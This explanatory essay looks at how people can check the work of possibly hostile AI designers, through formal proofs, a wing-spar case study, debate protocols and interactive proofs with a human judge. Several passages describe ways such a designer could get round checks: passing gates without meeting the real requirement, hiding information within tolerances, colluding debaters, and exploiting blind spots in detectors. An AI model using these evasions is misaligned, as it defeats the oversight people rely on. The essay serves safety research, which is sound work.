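| No two carts have the same crossing at the same time | Proof | Late carts |
| A cart stops before it reaches a person | Proof from an assumed braking rate, and measurement of that rate | Floors and loads that nobody tested |
| Forty people can leave the building in two minutes | A drill | Smoke, panic, a blocked door |
| Workers will notice a faulty cart in time | Judgement of experienced staff | Staff can be wrong |
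| The job losses are acceptable | Judgement | People disagree |

Measurements also require far more resources than software tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that AI systems write for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. Ordinary code usually comes with tests that an AI system can rerun after every edit. For a robot, somebody has to build the test and spend machine time running it, or use a simulator. Researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in the simulator also passes on the real machine.

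The result of a physical test can be wrong too. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of thirteen detectors that used image-interpreting models to judge whether a robot had done its task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. In another study they cite, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success condition missing from the instruction or a test that contradicted the instruction. These errors were accidental, but a designer who knows which failures a detector overlooks can cause those failures deliberately.

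### The case for proof in the physical world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only dependable way to control AI systems far more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro want every stage to require a proof. The design system would release only designs that are provably safe for humans, and without a safety proof the DNA synthesiser would not run and the drones would not take off.

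*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the approach into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainties. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Because the model includes uncertainty, the proof may establish a bound on a probability, such as "a cart hits a person with a probability below 1 in 100,000 per year".

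The owner can deal with the wet floor without predicting where the water will be, by requiring a proof for every braking rate from 0.8 to 3 m/s². The plan that runs carts at 2 m/s then fails. At 1.5 m/s, a cart stops within 1.86 metres even at the lowest braking rate, so a plan with that speed passes, and the designer gains nothing by sending the carts through puddles. However, the factory runs more slowly. The owner also has to know that braking rates vary and that they won't fall below 0.8 m/s², as they would if somebody spilled oil.

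Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. The original plan was to build the modelling and proof tools and then try them on real tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid.

### Missing rules, missing data and the wrong machine

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. Whether a new virus would harm people depends on what it does inside a human body over weeks or years. Simulating 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes was a notable achievement for University of Illinois researchers in 2022. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complicated.

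Even with a perfect set of rules, predicting a plan's effects requires a description of the starting conditions. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain at that level of detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes. The bottling plant would need much less, but nobody has a complete record of its floor, its wiring and its workers' habits.

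A proof also covers only the documented design, and the machine built from it may differ because somebody swapped a part or left one out. An attacker may instead exploit physical effects that the model leaves out. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells, which can't happen in the usual digital model of a memory chip. Engineers formally verified part of the Perseverance rover's landing system, but their proof covered a digital design, not the landing itself. One analysis of Mars missions attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure to software.

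Omohundro replies that engineers can plan for a proof from the start, as seL4's developers did. They also don't have to simulate everything. A weight on a spring is a simple example. Its total energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

never increases unless something pushes it, so its distance x from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness k of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of 2 joules, the limit is 20 centimetres, and it holds forever without anyone calculating the motion.

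He makes a similar argument about DNA. The machine that synthesises it can refuse every sequence that a responsible committee hasn't digitally signed, so it doesn't have to predict whether a sequence is dangerous. Sensors can delete the machine's secret keys if somebody opens the case. A proof then has to cover only the signature check and the tamper protection, which seems feasible. But the committee still has the hard task of deciding which sequences are safe, perhaps including some that an untrusted AI designed.

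Omohundro also uses bridges as an example. Engineers follow precise design rules, bridges rarely fall down, and software could prove that an AI's bridge follows every rule. This is a good argument that formal methods can be useful outside computers. It is less convincing when the designer is hostile, because people wrote the rules for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile designer can look for a bridge that obeys every rule and fails in a way the rules don't cover. Omohundro accepts that current engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand such an adversary, and wants proofs that account for every attack available to a stated class of attackers.

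To prove that a program carries out no attacks, someone would have to list the possible attacks or model the world well enough to derive them, and the harm may occur in a system outside the model. For example, a program could send normal requests to someone else's database and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that database and of everything else the program can reach.

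The critics seem right about broad claims, such as a proof that a plan will harm nobody, but their objections are much weaker against narrow claims that people can enforce, such as a speed limit built into a cart or a machine that rejects unsigned orders.

### What the wing-spar study proved and what it left to a person

In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) proposes deciding for each piece of an engineering project whether AI may be used and what evidence its work needs. If an exact automatic check exists, the AI's work has to pass it. If a task recurs often, engineers can measure how often a statistical filter lets bad work through. Otherwise, a named person has to accept the AI's draft, or the AI may only give advice. Some pieces are left to established software or people, without AI.

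Tan tried this on a section of a wing spar, the beam that runs along the inside of an aircraft wing. The work consisted of 17 pieces, and Tan set the rules for each before starting. The table shows some of them.

| Piece of work | What the AI did | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|
| Program that generates the spar's geometry | Wrote it | Automatic measurements |
| Whether that geometry suits the analysis | Compiled evidence | Tan |
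| Criteria for passing | Helped draft them | Tan, before any results existed |
| Stress and buckling calculations | Nothing | Established software |
| What to conclude from unclear results | Proposed findings | Tan |

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the geometry program without access to the checking software. The automatic gate ran the program, required it to produce exactly one geometry file, opened that file in a fresh process and measured the shape. Its 23 checks covered features such as the outlines, holes, stiffeners and overall size, and the program passed all of them at the first attempt. Nobody has proved that the gate is correct, but Tan had tested it beforehand on 32 cases, including deliberately altered shapes that it had to reject, and it gave the expected answer every time.

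If the gate works correctly, a pass therefore means that the shape matches the written description within the stated tolerances. The spar could still be a poor one, and Tan doesn't claim otherwise.

This arrangement helps against a hostile designer because the later steps use only the measured shape, not the AI's code. But somebody has to run that code once, and Tan didn't show that the operating system would have confined a malicious program. A designer could also hide information within the tolerances. If a shape had 50 dimensions, each with 100 distinguishable values within its tolerance, they could hold about 330 bits.

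The stress calculation failed a test that Tan had set in advance. Such software divides the surface into small pieces, and the calculated stress should settle as the pieces get smaller. Tan had decided to accept a stress result only if it changed by no more than 5 percent between the medium and the fine division. At the highest upward load, the stress in the flange (the broad strip along the spar) rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9 percent relative to the fine-division figure. The metal begins to deform permanently at 469 megapascals, so even the higher figure appears to leave a wide margin, but the software did not pass the result and referred the question to Tan.

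The approved rule excluded the clamped end of the spar, where such calculations often produce misleading peaks. It did not exclude the tip, where the load is applied and where the peak appeared. Tan later examined the flange with both ends excluded and found that the stress there changed by only about 0.2 percent, but did not change the original verdict. The buckling criterion, for which the evidence was complete, passed with a factor of 4.8 against a required 1.5.

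Tan was the author, the engineer and the reviewer, so the study shows that somebody can carry out this procedure, but not that it makes aircraft safer. Fixing the criteria first was still a sensible precaution, because an AI system that could adjust the rule after seeing the stresses could easily have found a version that passed.

Tan also derives a formula for whether a gate of this kind improves on the old way of working. If the gate is correct and rejected cases go back to a process as good as the old one, the probability of a good result changes by

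P(E)·(q − γ).

Here P(E) is the share of the AI's designs that pass the formal check. Among the cases where the AI's design passes, q is how often the old process would have failed, and γ is how often the AI's design doesn't meet the real requirement. If 90 percent pass, q is 2 percent and γ is 3 percent, the new process fails 0.9 percentage points more often than the old one. γ may well be small if the designer is honest. But a hostile designer looks for designs that pass the check without meeting the requirement, so γ could be close to 1, and measuring it on honest designs won't reveal this.

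### Letting two AI systems argue

Many questions about the bottling plant, such as whether workers will notice a faulty cart, depend on a person's judgement. The interactive proofs described earlier can't settle these questions because they need the claim written as a formula. A supervisor can say whether a crossing looks safe, but there is no formula for that judgement.

Theorists model the supervisor as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. A proof method relativizes if it still works when the computation may consult any such oracle. Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize.

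In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. One AI system defends a claim, a second attacks it, and a person decides who is right. For the plant, the first system might claim that the carts can always stop in time. The second replies that on Tuesdays the carts cross the washing area ten minutes after the hoses have run, and the first denies that the floor is still wet by then. The person can now check the floor instead of having to understand the whole plan. Irving and colleagues showed that a debate between ideal players can settle every question in PSPACE, and this result does relativize.

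The ideal players in that theorem have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, requires only debaters that run in polynomial time. In the simplest case, the first debater writes down every step of a calculation, including each answer it expects from a person, and the second points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the record has a million steps, the debaters can find the disputed one in about 20 rounds by repeatedly checking whether they agree at the halfway point of the remaining steps. The amount of human judgement needed stays constant however long the calculation is.

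The method requires that such a record exists and that a person could check each step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open what happens if the debaters know only approximately what people would answer, as is normal for an AI system, or if the people make mistakes.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) list further assumptions that they think may be unrealistic. The two systems must be equally capable and have a reason to argue against each other, and one of them must be telling the truth. That last assumption holds only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If both debaters are copies of one hostile system, the second may keep quiet about the washing area, much as the AIs in Christiano's scheme might have coordinated their refusals.

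### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can also lose because it can't find the mistake in its opponent's argument. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated, and Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020.

Suppose two debaters are given a 2,048-bit number N, the product of two large primes that neither of them knows. The dishonest debater claims that N has no factor between 2 and its square root, divides this range into a million parts, and claims that each part contains no factor. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that one of the million claims is false. But it can't say which, because anyone who could find the right part could repeat the method on smaller and smaller ranges and soon factor N. If the judge insists on seeing the flawed step, the honest debater can only guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

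Here the honest side could at least show the judge the quick test, but there may be no such test in an argument about a factory or a medicine.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to give a probability for each. In the example, it can give each part of the range a 999,999 in a million probability of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent with one part containing a factor, and the estimator can make them without finding it. The prover then has to pick a smaller claim and show that its estimate is wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the factor is either.

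The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. This excludes some honest arguments. Suppose a plan is safe, but only because each of its million steps is safe. An estimator that gives each step a 999,999 in a million probability of being safe would expect one dangerous step, while an estimator that gives each step a probability of 1 would expect none. The conclusion then depends on differences of one in a million, so the guarantee doesn't seem to cover a search for a single sabotaged step.

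### Training a model to write checkable answers

The theorems describe what good players could do, and training real models to play is a separate problem. In July 2024 OpenAI published an early experiment called a prover-verifier game. A large model wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one learned to check them. The large model's task was sometimes to write a correct solution and sometimes a wrong one, but in both cases it had to get the small model to accept it.

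After OpenAI trained the large model only to get the right answer, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging those of a less heavily trained model. The game made the solutions easier to judge but kept only about half of the improvement in accuracy. The models are long out of date. The experiment also relied on an answer key to identify wrong solutions, and no such key exists for factory plans.

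Related work trains models to give real interactive proofs. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues call these self-proving models. Chen and colleagues point out that this work concentrates on calculations that already have interactive proofs, so it doesn't help with questions that need a person's judgement.

### One prover and a few questions for a person

Chen and colleagues wanted to do without the second debater, but other researchers have proved that no interactive proof with a single prover works for every calculation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check each one.

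Their main solution applies to robust calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the plant has 10,000 crossings and the AI claims that the supervisor would call at least 90 percent of them convenient. If the true share is above 91 percent or below 89 percent, changing 1 percent of the answers can't change the outcome, so ε is 1 percent. The version that requires the least work from the user goes as follows.

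1. The AI writes down all the questions and answers and commits to them by sending a short digest.
2. It gives a short cryptographic argument that the answers behind the digest lead to the claimed result.
3. The user picks 2/ε of the answers at random, here 200, has the AI reveal them, and puts the same questions to the supervisor.

If more than 1 percent of the answers are false, the probability that all 200 are correct is at most 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Ten repetitions take 2,000 questions and reduce this probability to about 2 in a billion. If at most 1 percent are false, the result is still right because the calculation is robust. In this example, the user could also estimate the share without the AI, but would need roughly a thousand questions to reduce the chance of error to the same 13 percent.

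Chen and colleagues have another version for a designer that might break the cryptography. In this version, the verifier does more work and the number of rounds grows with the depth of the calculation.

A practical problem is that the AI has to know what the supervisor would say. If every answer must match, an honest AI that predicts 1 percent of the answers wrong would pass a check of 200 questions only about 13 percent of the time. The user would have to allow a few mismatches and ask more questions to compensate.

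A hidden sabotaged step is a worse problem because the claim "every crossing is safe" is false if even one of the 10,000 is dangerous, so it isn't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, might make many tasks robust. That helps against careless answers, but it doesn't save any questions here. With 11 people per crossing, a liar has to falsify only six of 110,000 answers to hide one dangerous crossing. The fraction ε must then be below about 1 in 18,000, so the user needs more than 36,000 spot checks, compared with 10,000 questions to ask one person about every crossing.

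Another protocol doesn't need robustness, and the user asks the oracle only one question, provided that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Suppose a database returns the square of any number, with arithmetic modulo 101 as before, and a program queries it for the squares of 3 and 5. The AI encodes the questions as G(X) = 2X + 1, so that G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5, and the answers as F(X) = (2X + 1)². To claim that the second answer is 26 instead of 25, it has to commit to a different polynomial of degree 2, which agrees with the correct one for at most 2 of the 101 values of X. The user picks a random u, asks the database for the square of G(u) and compares the result with the committed polynomial's value at u. With a million questions, a database polynomial of degree 100 and a field of 2^128 elements, a false polynomial passes with probability at most about 3 × 10^-31.

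A person's judgement doesn't follow such a polynomial, and a random u usually doesn't correspond to any real question about the plant. Any ordinary database can be extended to a polynomial, but someone the user trusts must then calculate its value at u, which generally means reading the whole database.

Nobody has yet tested these protocols in practice. Chen and colleagues also assume that the user can describe the calculation but lacks the computing power to carry it out. The carts' owner would have to decide in advance which questions to ask about each crossing and how to combine the answers. If nobody thought to ask whether the floor is wet, the carts could still hit someone even if the AI proved its result honestly.
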